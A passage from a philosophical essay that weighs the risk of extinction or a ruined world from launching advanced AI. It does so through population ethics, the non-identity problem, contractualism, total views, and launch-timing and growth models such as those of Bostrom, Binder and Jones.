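If Broome is right, success doesn't benefit the people it brings into existence, however wonderful their lives, so the claim that the gamble is in their interest fails. A defender of the gamble might answer that a good life is good for the person who has it, even if it isn't better for her than never existing. That may be true, but finding a break-even risk requires comparing taking the gamble with declining it. Without that comparison, the defender can't say that a 10% risk is worth taking for these people and a 99% risk is not.

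Parfit allowed in 1984 that causing someone to exist might benefit her. He made the idea central to his last work on the subject, *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), which defends wide person-affecting principles. These principles count what he calls existential benefits, the good that people receive by coming to exist with lives worth living. The 14-year-old's child receives such a benefit, but a child she had later would receive a greater one, so she has a reason to wait.

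On this view, success benefits the people it creates, but everyone who never exists misses out. If someone will be born only if the gamble succeeds, a gamble with a 10% risk of extinction raises her chance of existing from zero to 90%, and one with a 99% risk raises it from zero to 1%. The gamble is therefore in her interest at any risk short of certain failure. For someone who will be born only if we delay, the gamble removes her only chance of existing, so it would be against her interest even if it were perfectly safe.

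No level of risk can be acceptable to both of them. A defender could add up the benefits to all possible people and choose the policy with the largest total, but would then have to consider the total value of the future, which extinction would destroy.

Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz have proposed a middle position. They think existing can be better for a person than never existing, but deny Broome's first step, the claim that never existing would then have been worse for her. A comparison of what is better *for someone* involves that person as well as the two alternatives, so it can hold only if she exists. They suggest imagining a guardian angel who prefers things purely for the sake of the person in his care. He can be glad for your sake that you exist, but if you had never existed, he would have had no one to care about.

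This looks like what the defender needs, since people gain from a success and nobody loses by never being born. But to calculate whether a gamble is in someone's interest, she has to put a value on every possible outcome, including an extinction in which that person never exists. If she enters zero for that outcome, she is treating it as worse for the person than a good life, as on Parfit's view. If she counts only the outcomes in which the person exists, the gamble looks equally good at a 10% risk of extinction and at 99%, just as the survivors would approve of it at either risk. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz may be right about what we can say of people who exist, but that doesn't set a limit on the risk.

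### A mistake about probability

The argument that nobody in the future can complain also assumes that the woman of 2200 would almost certainly never have existed if we had been more careful. Roberts argued in *The Non-identity Fallacy* (2007) that people draw the wrong conclusion from this, and developed the point in a draft, *Modal Ethics Part I* (2016).

Suppose that I shoot Harry in the arm, and that if I hadn't, I would have shot him in the heart. Roberts notes that this is no excuse, because I could have not shot him at all, even if I wouldn't have. Similarly, the fact that the woman of 2200 would otherwise not exist is no excuse if she could also have existed and been better off. The usual reply is that this was possible but so unlikely that we can ignore it.

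Roberts answers with a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A man called Luc takes a pill that makes him mildly euphoric and impairs the child he then conceives, Andy. Suppose the impairment shortens Andy's life from 75 years to 60. If Luc had taken an aspirin instead, any of about 200 million sperm cells could have reached the egg, so Andy's chance of being conceived would have been roughly one in 200 million. His expected lifespan would then have been 75 years divided by 200 million, or about 12 seconds. Since 60 years of life is better than 12 expected seconds, it seems Andy should be grateful for the pill.

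But before Luc took anything, Andy was as unlikely to be conceived if Luc took the pill as if he took the aspirin. His expected lifespan was about 9 seconds with the pill (one two-hundred-millionth of 60 years) and 12 seconds with the aspirin, so the aspirin was better for him. The mistake, which Roberts calls the nonidentity fallacy, is to compare the life Andy actually got from the pill with the life he could have expected from the aspirin. Someone who had the same tiny chance of winning either of two lotteries should have preferred the one with the bigger prize, even if she happened to win the smaller one.

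The AI case works the same way if the woman of 2200 was equally unlikely to exist whatever we did. Suppose that if humanity survives, her chance of being born is one in a trillion. The table compares a hurried launch with a careful one.

| Outcome | Her lifespan if she is born | Chance with a hurried launch | Chance with a careful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 200 years | 70% | 90% |
| Ruined world | 30 years | 20% | 5% |
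| Extinction | Never born | 10% | 5% |

The hurried launch gives her 146 trillionths of a year in expectation, and the careful one gives her about 181 trillionths. So the careful launch was in her ex ante interest, and if she is born into the ruined world, she can complain on that ground. The risk of extinction also counts against the hurried launch, because it lowers her chance of being born.

Roberts treats this as removing an obstacle to the complaint, but she needs further principles to show that the act was wrong. In easy cases, such as Andy's, an alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. In the case of AI, a careful launch would probably lead to the deaths of some people now alive, so the woman's complaint would have to be weighed against theirs. Her principles also apply only to people who exist at some point in the world that results from the choice, so after an extinction,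 people who were never born have no complaint, even though the gamble was against their interest too.

The best reply to Roberts is that the losses are far too small to explain why it was wrong to impair a child or ruin a world. Andy lost less than three expected seconds of life when Luc chose the pill, and the woman of 2200 lost about a thousandth of a second. Nobody would have objected if Luc had taken three expected seconds from an existing person, for example by giving her a lift to the station.

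Roberts could say instead that Andy lost 15 years, because he could have had a 75-year life. She compares Luc to someone who has to open a safe to disarm a bomb but doesn't know the combination. This person *can* open the safe, since nothing prevents her from dialling the right number. But we would not blame her for dialling the wrong one, and Luc had no better chance of giving Andy the longer life than she had of opening the safe.

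We get the 15 years back if we add together the tiny losses of all 200 million children Luc might have conceived. This suggests that what he did wrong was to give *whichever child he had* 15 years less than that child could have had. But Andy can't make that complaint as the particular person he is. It applies to him as the occupant of a position, which is much how Kumar treats the people of the further future.

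Roberts also concedes that a person's odds of existing can differ between options. A risky fertility treatment may raise a particular child's chance of being conceived so much that it is in the child's interest. She doubts that using it is clearly wrong if the child has no better option and nobody else suffers. AI could resemble such a treatment. If success led to ten times as many people being born in later centuries as delay would, each possible person might be ten times as likely to exist if AI succeeded. If their lives were otherwise equally good, they would break even at a 90% risk of extinction. But by the same reasoning, a government could serve the interests of future people just by making everyone have more children. A defender who finds that absurd has reason to doubt that raising someone's chance of existing serves that person's interests.

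### Who the defence still covers

The next table applies the two main answers about existence to the four groups introduced at the start. It assumes that each possible person would be born in only one of the outcomes, as before, and that all the lives are worth having.

| Group | If existing cannot be better than never existing | If it can |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Depends on the size of the risk and the gain | The same |
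| People born only if AI comes soon and goes well | Neither for nor against their interest | In their interest at any risk below 100% |
| People born only if AI is delayed or stopped | Neither for nor against their interest | Against their interest at any risk, even zero |
| People born after a catastrophe that leaves survivors | Neither for nor against their interest | In their interest only because the gamble might fail |

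The bottom right entry is the strangest. If existence is a benefit, people born into a ruined world gained from the gamble, but they gained because it ended in disaster. Making AI safer would have reduced their chance of being born. People who defend AI development for the sake of future people do not have this kind of benefit in mind.

Roberts would object that the rows are too sharply separated, since before we act, any possible person has some minute chance of being born whatever we choose. If we drop the rows and use her method, the gamble can be for or against a future person's interest depending on the risk, as it should be. But to be in that person's interest, the gamble must then be better for them than both a careful launch and no launch, and the woman of 2200 gains nothing from our hurry unless it improves her world or her chance of being born.

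The ex ante defence works as it does for the child in surgery only in the first row, which includes children whose conception AI has not yet affected. Other children are conceived because developers went ahead, but before anyone knows the result. For them, a safe outcome is better than an early death, but whether the gamble as a whole was in their interest depends on whether being conceived was a benefit.

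## Duties owed to future people whoever they turn out to be

Any child conceived in Andy's place could have made his best complaint against Luc. Some philosophers think we owe duties to whoever comes to occupy a position, such as "my first child" or "the people of 2200". If they are right, a woman born in 2200 can complain about a reckless AI launch even though she would not exist without it.

### Whoever has the next accident

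Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, describes a safety officer called Tess who gets drivers to wear seat belts. A year later, she is pleased to find that people hurt in road accidents have less serious injuries. But her campaign also changed who had accidents, by changing when people set off and how they drove. Perhaps none of this year's victims would have been injured without it. Tess still seems to have done her job well, since her job was to look after accident victims, whoever they were.

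Philosophers call concern for whoever fits a description *de dicto*, and concern for a particular individual *de re*. Hare thinks *de dicto* concern matters morally and explains why a woman might have reason to delay having a child. She can want her child, whoever that is, to be healthy.

The Tess example is not a clean test, however, because seat belts also lower each driver's risk of serious injury, which alone would explain why she did well. Suppose instead that she closed a road, and the diversion caused young drivers to have minor accidents in place of old drivers having serious ones. The injury figures might improve just as much, but it is less obvious that she would have done well by accident victims. The example of the general who joins the winning side has the same problem. A de dicto improvement is most convincing when it comes with a better chance for particular people, and people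 not yet conceived seem to lack that.

Hare later took a different approach, according to a review of his book *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Suppose you can row left and rescue one stranded person in three hours, or row right and rescue another in two and a half. If anyone is as likely to be on the left as on the right, going right gives each person better prospects. Hare treats the non-identity problem as another case of not knowing whom you will help. His argument works for future people only if each possible person is equally likely to exist whatever we choose, as in Roberts's comparison of the two lotteries. It also leaves each of them with the same tiny stake.

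### Kumar's argument

Kumar avoids minute stakes by asking what people in a certain position could reasonably object to. He relies on *contractualism*, the theory T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this theory, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. We decide this by comparing individuals' objections one at a time, without adding them up. A pedestrian can object to a principle that lets people drive as fast as they like, because she may be killed. A driver can object to a speed limit, because he will get home later. Her objection is stronger, so speeding is wrong, however many drivers would get home later.

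Nobody can consult every pedestrian before driving to work, so contractualists consider the interests that people in a given situation typically have. Kumar calls these interests a *standpoint*. A driver doesn't need to know who is crossing the road, because almost any pedestrian wants to avoid injury. Kumar argues that if morality required detailed knowledge of each person affected, we could hardly ever be confident that we were acting permissibly.

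Kumar next considers what it means to put someone at risk. To work out your risk of going bald before 50, you choose a group of people like you and find out how many of them went bald by that age. The risk depends on which group, or *reference class*, you choose. In Kumar's main illustration, doctors tell a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving, because otherwise the baby may have severe birth defects. The couple ignore the advice and have a healthy child who turns out never to have carried the dangerous mutation. Kumar thinks they put their child at risk anyway, because risk depends on what people could reasonably have known when they acted. He might have added that if they had taken the advice, they would have had a different child.

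Parfit called his buried nuclear waste case the Risky Policy. Kumar says the relevant reference class there is the people who will live in the further future. People in that position typically have strong reason not to die at 40, and the community's only competing reason was a slightly higher standard of living, so future people could reasonably reject a principle that permitted the policy. The community wrongs them even if the earthquake never comes, just as the speeding driver wronged the family he didn't hit.

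A sceptic could object that we use general descriptions only because we don't know enough about individuals. An insurer, for example, revises its estimate of a customer's risk when it learns more about her. In the Risky Policy, we already know that none of the people who later fall ill would have existed if we had chosen the safe policy. It seems arbitrary to rely on a description that leaves out this important fact.

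Kumar answers that anyone has reason not to want to die at 40, so the objection to a short life does not depend on what would otherwise have happened to the same person. He also assumes that a standpoint does not include an interest in coming to exist, so people cannot weigh the benefit of existing against the objection. We need a comparison only when we ask whether some other principle would burden anyone as badly. We then compare how well people would live under each policy, whether or not they are the same people.

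Kumar could have drawn the simpler conclusion that the policy is wrong without wronging anybody. He resists this because he thinks duties we owe to particular people normally take priority over other moral reasons. Politicians who say that cutting carbon emissions will eliminate jobs often assume that the interests of the living come first, and Kumar thinks this assumption would be harder to dismiss if our duties to future people were impersonal. The same applies to AI, where people now alive have a great deal at stake.

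### Would they waive the complaint?

Parfit's point that the teenage mother's son could waive any right she had violated also seems to support the community's case. If people can foresee that everyone affected will waive a complaint, it is hard to see why the complaint should stop them from acting.

Kumar considers a version of this argument that appeals to contractualism. Contractualists think we should act in ways we can justify to others because doing so lets us live with them on terms of mutual respect. Wronging someone damages that relationship. But the victims of the Risky Policy are glad to be alive and cannot wholly regret the decision that led to their birth. If they bear no grudge, the wrong does not seem to have damaged their relationship with the people who made that decision.

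He replies that we regret a decision and judge it morally from different positions. A woman deciding whether she regrets the policy considers how it has affected her own life. To judge the people who chose it, she should consider how they could have expected it to affect people in the further future. On that evidence, they were willing to shorten other people's lives for a small gain, so she can blame them and still be glad that she was born.

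People do combine such attitudes. A man whose grandparents met in a labour camp may be glad that they met and still condemn those who built it. This doesn't prove Kumar right, however, since the man can condemn the builders for what they did to his grandparents.

Kumar also says that whether a person has been wronged does not depend on how she feels about her treatment. He needs to explain why feelings can matter in other cases, such as when a patient's agreement makes surgery permissible. The best answer is probably Gunderson's, that consent gives people control only if it comes before the act. The earthquake victims could choose not to press their complaint, but that looks more like forgiveness than permission.

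### When the answer depends on the description

If what we owe people depends on a general description of them, then what we are permitted to do may depend on which description we choose. Under the *ex ante Pareto* principle, which almost everyone accepts, we should not choose an option if another gives at least one person better prospects and nobody worse ones. Mahtani (2017) found in *The ex ante pareto principle* that this principle has the same problem, because a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to her.

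*Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* (2020), her later paper on the subject, describes a doctor with one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose is worth 10 units of well-being to either patient, and half a dose is worth 4. The doctor hears that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will come later. She knows that these are Alice and Belinda but not which is which. She can give the whole dose to Ms Smith or divide it equally between the two.

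| Policy | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dose to the first arrival | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Half a dose each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Alice and Belinda each have an even chance of being the first arrival, so the expected outcome for each under the first policy is half of 10. The doctor has the same patients and the same evidence however she thinks of them, but the first policy is better for both if she thinks of them by their first names and terrible for Ms Jones if she thinks of them by their surnames.

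The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose two countries are equally likely to win a race to build superintelligence. People in the winning country will live for 150 years and people in the losing one for 50. If the countries signed a treaty to build it together, everyone would live for 90 years. People in each country can expect 100 years from a race, so racing seems to be in everyone's interest. But the people of *the losing country*, whichever that is, would live 40 years longer under the treaty.

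Mahtani argues that using ordinary names instead of descriptions that may seem artificial, such as "the losing country", would not solve the problem. We can easily give a proper name to whoever fits a description, and a decision-maker might know much more about Ms Jones than about Belinda. Deciding which descriptions count would itself be a moral choice, whereas the principle was supposed to require only concern for each person's prospects.

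Mahtani considers two repairs. The first counts a policy as better for everyone if it is better for them under *some* way of referring to them. But a doctor could then refer to her patients in a way that gave each an equal share of the total, perhaps by assigning labels with the roll of a die, and the principle would amount to choosing the largest total. Mahtani prefers the second repair, which requires the policy to be better for everyone under *every* way of referring to them. The doctor then cannot say that the first policy is better for both patients, and the race between the two countries also fails this requirement.

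Gustafsson and Kacper Kowalczyk argued in 2025 that a better solution saves the original principle, and that the puzzle would do limited damage to ethics even if it were unsolved. How much it damages the case for AI depends largely on how people's fates are related. If everyone had the same to gain from success, the same to lose from catastrophe and the same life without AI, it would make no difference how we referred to them. The problem arises when some people gain and others lose.

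Mahtani's method does not directly apply to people born after the decision, because it assumes a fixed population whose size the decision-maker knows. But it still challenges Kumar's view. He describes those at risk as people who will live in the further future, and says that a reference class has to be morally defensible as well as knowable. Someone born on the losing side of an AI race could ask why she should be grouped under the same description as the winners.

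### Objecting before the outcome and after it

Contractualists have a similar disagreement. On the *ex ante* version of the theory, people object to the prospects a principle gives them, so we discount a possible harm by the probability that it will happen to them. Kumar accepts this, but he assigns the probability to a standpoint rather than to a particular person. On the *ex post* version, people object to the outcomes they would face, so whoever turns out to lose has a complaint of her own.

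Johann Frick defended the first version in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a million children threatened by a fatal virus. One vaccine would certainly save all of them but leave each with a paralysed leg. A second would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Frick thinks the government may choose the second vaccine, even though about 1,000 children would die, because each child has better prospects with it. He thinks it may not choose a vaccine that was certain to fail in 1,000 children whom doctors could already identify, because those children could reasonably object to dying so that others could walk normally.

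An ex post contractualist doubts that this difference can matter so much. Suppose the second vaccine fails only in children with a certain gene, and a sealed envelope contains their names. While the envelope stays sealed, the second vaccine is in every child's interest. Once an official opens it, 1,000 children have a decisive objection, and he knows in advance that they will, whichever names are inside. It seems odd that he could make the policy permissible by leaving the envelope sealed.

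Kowalczyk (2022) discusses a starker case. Someone has locked three people in suitcases, put two on a track in front of a runaway trolley and left the third on a footbridge above it, and nobody knows who is where. You can stop the trolley by toppling the suitcase on the footbridge into its path, which would lower each person's risk of death from two in three to one in three. But the person on the footbridge was in no danger until you toppled the suitcase.

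The two versions can also have different implications for AI. Suppose people in 2200 will live for 80 years without AI. With it, each has a 95% chance of living for 120 years and a 5% chance of living for 30 years in a ruined world. The table compares the objection of someone who loses from the gamble with that of someone who would lose if we declined it. In the first column of results, AI goes well for everyone or badly for everyone. In the second, it is certain to go well for 19 people in 20 and ruin the life of the other one.

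| Version of contractualism | Everyone shares one fate | One person in 20 is certain to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 2.5 years against 38: permissible | 2.5 years against 38: permissible |
| Ex post, discounted by the chance that the outcome happens | 2.5 years against 38: permissible | 50 years against 40: wrong |
| Ex post, with no discount | 50 years against 40: wrong | 50 years against 40: wrong |

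The undiscounted version of the ex post approach is very hard to accept. Suppose a doctor can cure a severe migraine, but there is a one in 100 billion chance that the treatment will kill a passer-by. Under this version, she would have to leave the patient in pain, since death is much worse than a migraine. Defenders of the ex post approach therefore usually discount complaints by the chance that the bad outcome will happen at all.

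If we discount a complaint by the probability that anyone will suffer the harm, the complaints against a shared catastrophe are weaker than those against a harm that is certain to fall on somebody. A 5% chance that everyone in 2200 has a ruined life gives each of them a complaint discounted by 95%. If it is certain that one person in 20 will have a ruined life, that person's complaint is not discounted, although the expected number of ruined lives is the same. Many people would think the shared catastrophe at least as bad.

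In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022), Emma Curran applied this reasoning to efforts to prevent disasters. Suppose a safety project would lower the chance of everyone dying by one in a million. Among 8 billion people, that prevents 8,000 expected deaths, but a person with 40 years left to live gains only about 21 minutes of expected life. If we may not add people's claims together, we must consider each one separately, and each is tiny whether we assess it ex ante or ex post. A single patient who will die without treatment has a much stronger claim. Curran concludes that people who reject adding up claims will find it hard to accept *longtermism*, the view that protecting the far future is among our most important moral tasks.

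However, her argument is about helping people, whereas AI developers would be creating a danger. The numbers also differ. For someone with 40 years to live, a 5% risk of death lowers life expectancy by two years. That gives them a serious objection on any version of contractualism, unless they gain enough to outweigh the loss.

### The safer alternative

An AI launch that looks excellent compared with doing nothing may look poor compared with a more careful launch. Suppose that developers could wait ten years and reduce the risk of a ruined world in 2200 from 5% to 1%. The people of 2200 would lose nothing by the delay, since either launch would be long past. Their life expectancy would be about 119 years with the careful launch and 115.5 with the hurried one. On the ex ante view, this difference of 3.6 years gives them an objection to the hurried launch, and none of them has an objection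 to the careful one.

The ex post view leads to a similar result. If AI were certain to ruin one life in 20 after a hurried launch and one in 100 after a careful one, four more people in every 100 would lose about 90 years each because of the hurry. In Kumar's terms, a principle permitting the hurried launch can be rejected because another principle would burden people in the further future less.

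But contractualists have to consider the complaints of everyone affected. Suppose a patient has three years to live and AI could give him 20 more. If developers hurry, he has a 95% chance of living 23 years, but if they launch carefully, he will die before the launch. Delay would therefore take about 19 expected years from him, while hurrying would take 3.6 from a person in 2200. If we compare individual complaints ex ante, the patient's is much stronger, and it makes no difference that there may be billions of future people with the opposing complaint.

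So contractualism does not automatically favour the future, although people who invoke it often hope it will. Scanlon's theory gained much of its appeal from protecting individuals' claims from being outweighed by the smaller claims of many others, and in this case the individual it protects wants the launch.

There are several possible replies. Many contractualists think we need a stronger justification for endangering people, such as those living in 2200, than for failing to rescue someone, such as the patient. With these numbers, though, an imposed loss would have to count more than five times as much as a missed rescue to outweigh the patient's claim. One could also look for other ways of helping the patient, such as medical AI that poses no such danger. Frick doesn't think that justifying ourselves to each person is the whole of morality, so he could allow the number of lives at stake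 to override the patient's complaint.

The ex post view protects future people more than the ex ante view does when their fates are separate, because each person whose life is ruined by the hurry has a complaint of 90 years, against the patient's 19. When everyone shares one fate, that complaint falls back to 3.6 years. The ex post view therefore gives the people of 2200 no more protection than the ex ante view does against the kind of AI disaster that worries most people.

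### If nobody is left

All these objections are made on behalf of someone living in 2200. In a note, Kumar considers what happens if nobody turns out to occupy that person's position. He thinks choosing the risky policy was still wrong but that no one is wronged, as if the choice had created an entitlement that nobody is there to claim.

This answer makes sense for the Risky Policy, because the danger of an early death already made the policy wrong when the community chose it. It doesn't help when the danger is extinction. If a launch will either give everyone in 2200 a very good life or leave nobody alive, people in the further future have nothing to object to, however likely the second outcome is.

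In *Equality for Prospective People*, Voorhoeve uses the term *conditional expected well-being* for the prospects a possible person would have if she came to exist. It is a natural measure of what the people of 2200 could complain about, but it gives strange results when extinction is possible. Suppose that launching an AI system has a 90% chance of success, a 2% chance of a ruined world and an 8% chance of extinction. Given that someone is alive in 2200, her chance of living in the ruined world is about 2.2%. If developers changed the system so that every catastrophe killed everybody, that chance would fall to zero, so making the disaster worse would remove the only complaint that people in the further future had.

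In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four possible contractualist objections to extinction: people would never be born, civilisation and rational life would be lost, those alive at the time would suffer pain and early deaths, and the prospect of extinction would distress them. She argues that only the last two give anyone a reason to reject a principle permitting extinction. Someone who is never born has no standpoint from which to reject it, and the loss of civilisation matters to contractualists only through its effects on people. On her view, if everyone freely decided not to have children and was content with the result, humanity would die out without anyone acting wrongly.

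The distress may be a more serious objection than it sounds. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what we do would lose its point if we knew that humanity would end soon after our own deaths. A cancer researcher or a composer might find it hard to carry on. But an AI catastrophe might come without warning, and then people would die without having felt this loss of purpose.

Contractualists can therefore condemn a lasting catastrophe that leaves survivors much more easily than they can condemn extinction. People born into such a catastrophe would have poor lives, occupy the standpoint that Kumar describes, and be able to blame us. If humanity went extinct, only the people killed would have complaints, and those complaints would be equally strong if humanity had been about to die out anyway.

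Contractualists can say that extinction is also bad for reasons that do not depend on anyone's complaint, since Scanlon never claimed that what we owe to each other covers all of morality. But Kumar wanted our duties to future people to be personal partly because he thinks such duties take priority over impersonal reasons. If he is right, the personal claim of the patient with three years to live would normally take priority over the impersonal loss of every later generation.

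## Counting the people who would never exist

People who take an impersonal view can condemn human extinction without identifying anyone who could complain about it. They judge the AI gamble by how good the whole future would be under each outcome, and they think a future without people is worse than one full of good lives, even if it is worse for nobody. They think people may take the gamble if it improves the future in expectation, whatever the unborn would have said, and that otherwise even the agreement of everyone now alive could not justify it.

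### Adding up lives

The best-known impersonal theory is the *total view*, on which the best future is the one with the most welfare, after adding up the good in every life that is ever lived and subtracting the bad.

Suppose 100 villagers can either use up their land or conserve it. If they use it up, each of them will live 80 good years, and nobody will live there afterwards. If they conserve it, each will live 70 good years, and so will 100 descendants. Using up the land is better for the villagers, and the descendants could not object because they would never exist. But using it up produces 8,000 years of good life, while conserving it produces 14,000, so on the total view the villagers should conserve it.

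Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, because that war accounts for nearly all the deaths. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. The survivors of the first war could rebuild, and most of human history might still lie ahead, because civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth could stay habitable for another billion.

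With 8 billion people alive, the first war kills about 7.9 billion, and the second kills everyone, 80 million more. If the survivors' descendants got back to 8 billion and lived for 80 years each, 100 million people would be born every year, or a trillion over 10,000 years. On the total view, killing the last 80 million would therefore mean losing over a hundred times as many lives as killing the first 7.9 billion. In Bostrom's calculation for people now alive, the two wars are almost the same, because each person's risk of death is 99% in the first and 100% in the second.

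Parfit's conclusion that a war killing 99% of people would be much better than one killing everyone depends on the future being good. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Parfit claimed only that our descendants might make it very good. Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people. Even on the total view, a future can be worse than an empty one. If AI led to a tyranny in which billions of people suffered for thousands of years, that could be worse than extinction.

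### What a year of delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with an apparent argument that anyone who holds the total view should want technology to advance as fast as possible. Our local supercluster contains roughly 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean more than 10 trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom then argues that the same numbers are a reason for caution. Galaxies last for billions of years, and our actions are unlikely to delay settling them by more than a few decades. If humanity could spend a billion years among the stars, a delay of 10 million years would lose only 1% of that time. Raising the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would cause at least as large an expected loss, because it lowers the chance of having any of that future. He concludes that cutting the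 risk by one point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, and that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's priority "number one, two, three and four".

In the same paper, Bostrom considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway. If none of them can live long enough to see space colonised, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. But if there is even a 1% chance that medicine will stop ageing in time, they could gain enormously, provided they survive until then. Bostrom says such a utilitarian should therefore emphasise the speed of technological development, and balance the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

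His 2026 calculation for the living follows from that passage, so he has not changed his mind. The two papers give opposite advice because a living person who waits a year in the 2026 model has a 2.5% chance of dying and missing all the benefits, while humanity in the 2003 argument loses only one year out of a billion or more.

### A veil over everyone who might live

Some philosophers have tried to reach the impersonal conclusion from people's own interests, which would make hypothetical consent relevant again. Rawls placed the choosers in his hypothetical contract behind a *veil of ignorance*. According to *Critical-level utilitarianism and the population-ethics dilemma*, L. W. Sumner tried in 1978 to extend the veil to possible people.

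Suppose 1,000 people might live in the village, including the 100 who already do, and each chooser has an equal chance of being any of them. If the villagers use up the land, a chooser has a one in ten chance of living for 80 years, or 8 years in expectation. If they conserve it, she has a one in five chance of living for 70 years, or 14 in expectation, so she will vote to conserve. These figures are the village's total years of life divided by 1,000, so choosers behind this veil will always prefer the larger total. On this reasoning, an extinction risk from AI would be bad for every possible person.

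The argument goes wrong when it counts never existing as zero years of life and treats this as worse for the chooser than 70 years. If the never-born have no interests, nobody is worse off for not being born. We should then count only the years of those who live, which are 80 if the villagers use up the land and 70 if they conserve it, so the choosers would vote to use it up. *Critical-level utilitarianism and the population-ethics dilemma* identifies the main problem with Sumner's approach as its requirement that people benefit by coming into existence. A defender who accepts this requirement can use the veil, but only by assuming the most disputed step in the argument.

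Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, add that this veil lets people who will never live help choose the rules for those who do. But they show that leaving possible people out also causes a problem. Suppose the choosers know that they exist and that their choice will decide whether any later generation exists. They can infer that they belong to the first generation, and if they care only about their own standard of living, they will save nothing and have no descendants. In the case of AI, choosers who know that they exist whatever happens can infer that they are alive now, and they will reason as Bostrom's patients do.

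Their solution is to suppose that the choosers treat their decision as evidence about which principles society follows, but not as a cause of anything. A chooser who votes for a generous principle can then hope to learn that she belongs to a later, richer generation. With some further assumptions, the choosers maximise average welfare instead of total welfare. *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, also derives average welfare from the veil, on the ground that the veil cannot include an infinite number of people who never exist.

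Choosers who care about the average would still want to avoid extinction if they expected later lives to be much better than past ones. But they would gain nothing from a longer future of the same quality. They would also have to count a very good life as a loss if it fell slightly below the average, which is hard to believe.

Hammond (2020) derives a total from the veil of ignorance by assuming that each chooser has an equal chance of being in each position if her generation survives. The planner adds up everyone's welfare, discounted by the probability that humanity has died out. Hammond takes that probability as given, as if extinction came from an asteroid, but with AI the choosers are deciding how large it will be.

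### Waiting among other dangers

The 10-million-year figure in *Astronomical Waste* is valid only if humanity doesn't die out in the meantime from a pandemic or war that a well-aligned superintelligence might have prevented. Bostrom cites Binder's simple 2021 model of this trade-off, in which a planner wants only to maximise the chance that humanity ends up with an aligned superintelligence. Every year, humanity faces a fixed risk of dying out from other causes, while safety research reduces the risk of a disastrous launch.

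The planner should keep waiting as long as another year raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the background risk takes away. If the launch risk falls at rate *r* and the yearly background risk is *h*, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*). Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, as in one of Bostrom's examples. The table shows how much the best launch time depends on the yearly background risk.

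| What the planner loses by waiting | Yearly loss | Launch risk at the best time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people who die before the launch (Bostrom, 2026) | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
| Humanity's survival, in a very dangerous world | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| Humanity's survival, in a safer world | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| One year of a billion-year future (Bostrom, 2003) | One billionth | About one in 100 million | About 170 years |

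The last figure is unrealistic, since safety research won't improve at the same pace for 170 years. If it improved by only 3% a year, the best level of risk at which to launch in the safer world would be about 3%. So accepting a risk of a few per cent can be rational even for a planner who cares only about humanity's long-term survival. The model also implies that humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the system is, because a constant background risk would otherwise eventually kill everyone.

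This last result depends heavily on the background risk staying constant. If other measures lowered that risk, the planner should wait longer and accept less risk from AI. Like Bostrom's calculation for the living, the model leaves out lasting bad outcomes that people survive.

Wars destroy far more governments than species, so a government that cares mainly about its own survival faces a higher yearly risk than humanity does and will want to launch sooner. A new safety technique could do harm by lowering the launch risk just enough to persuade such a government to go ahead, while leaving that risk far above the level that would be best for humanity. This is a worry if someone would otherwise have held the government back. If it would have launched at a 9% risk anyway, lowering the risk to 5% does some good.

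### Jones's growth models

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. In his first model, using advanced AI for a year makes everyone 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times what a typical person spends in a year. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of a year's spending, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should go ahead. As people get richer, they value their lives more, and society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's spending.

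How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, society should run the AI for 40 years. People would be 55 times richer if they survived, but the chance of extinction would be one in three. If welfare has a ceiling, however rich people get, society should stop after 4.5 years in Jones's standard case, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't start at all in either case, because the loss already exceeds the gain.

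In Jones's second model, society takes the whole risk at once. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting, compared with a world where incomes grow by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average.

| How income affects welfare | 10% growth | Infinite income at once | 10% growth and death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no ceiling | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| A ceiling | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
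| A ceiling, with welfare levelling off faster | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If welfare has an upper limit, even infinite wealth is not worth a 10% risk of extinction. Longer lives are worth much more than wealth, because they add years of life, which is what extinction takes away.

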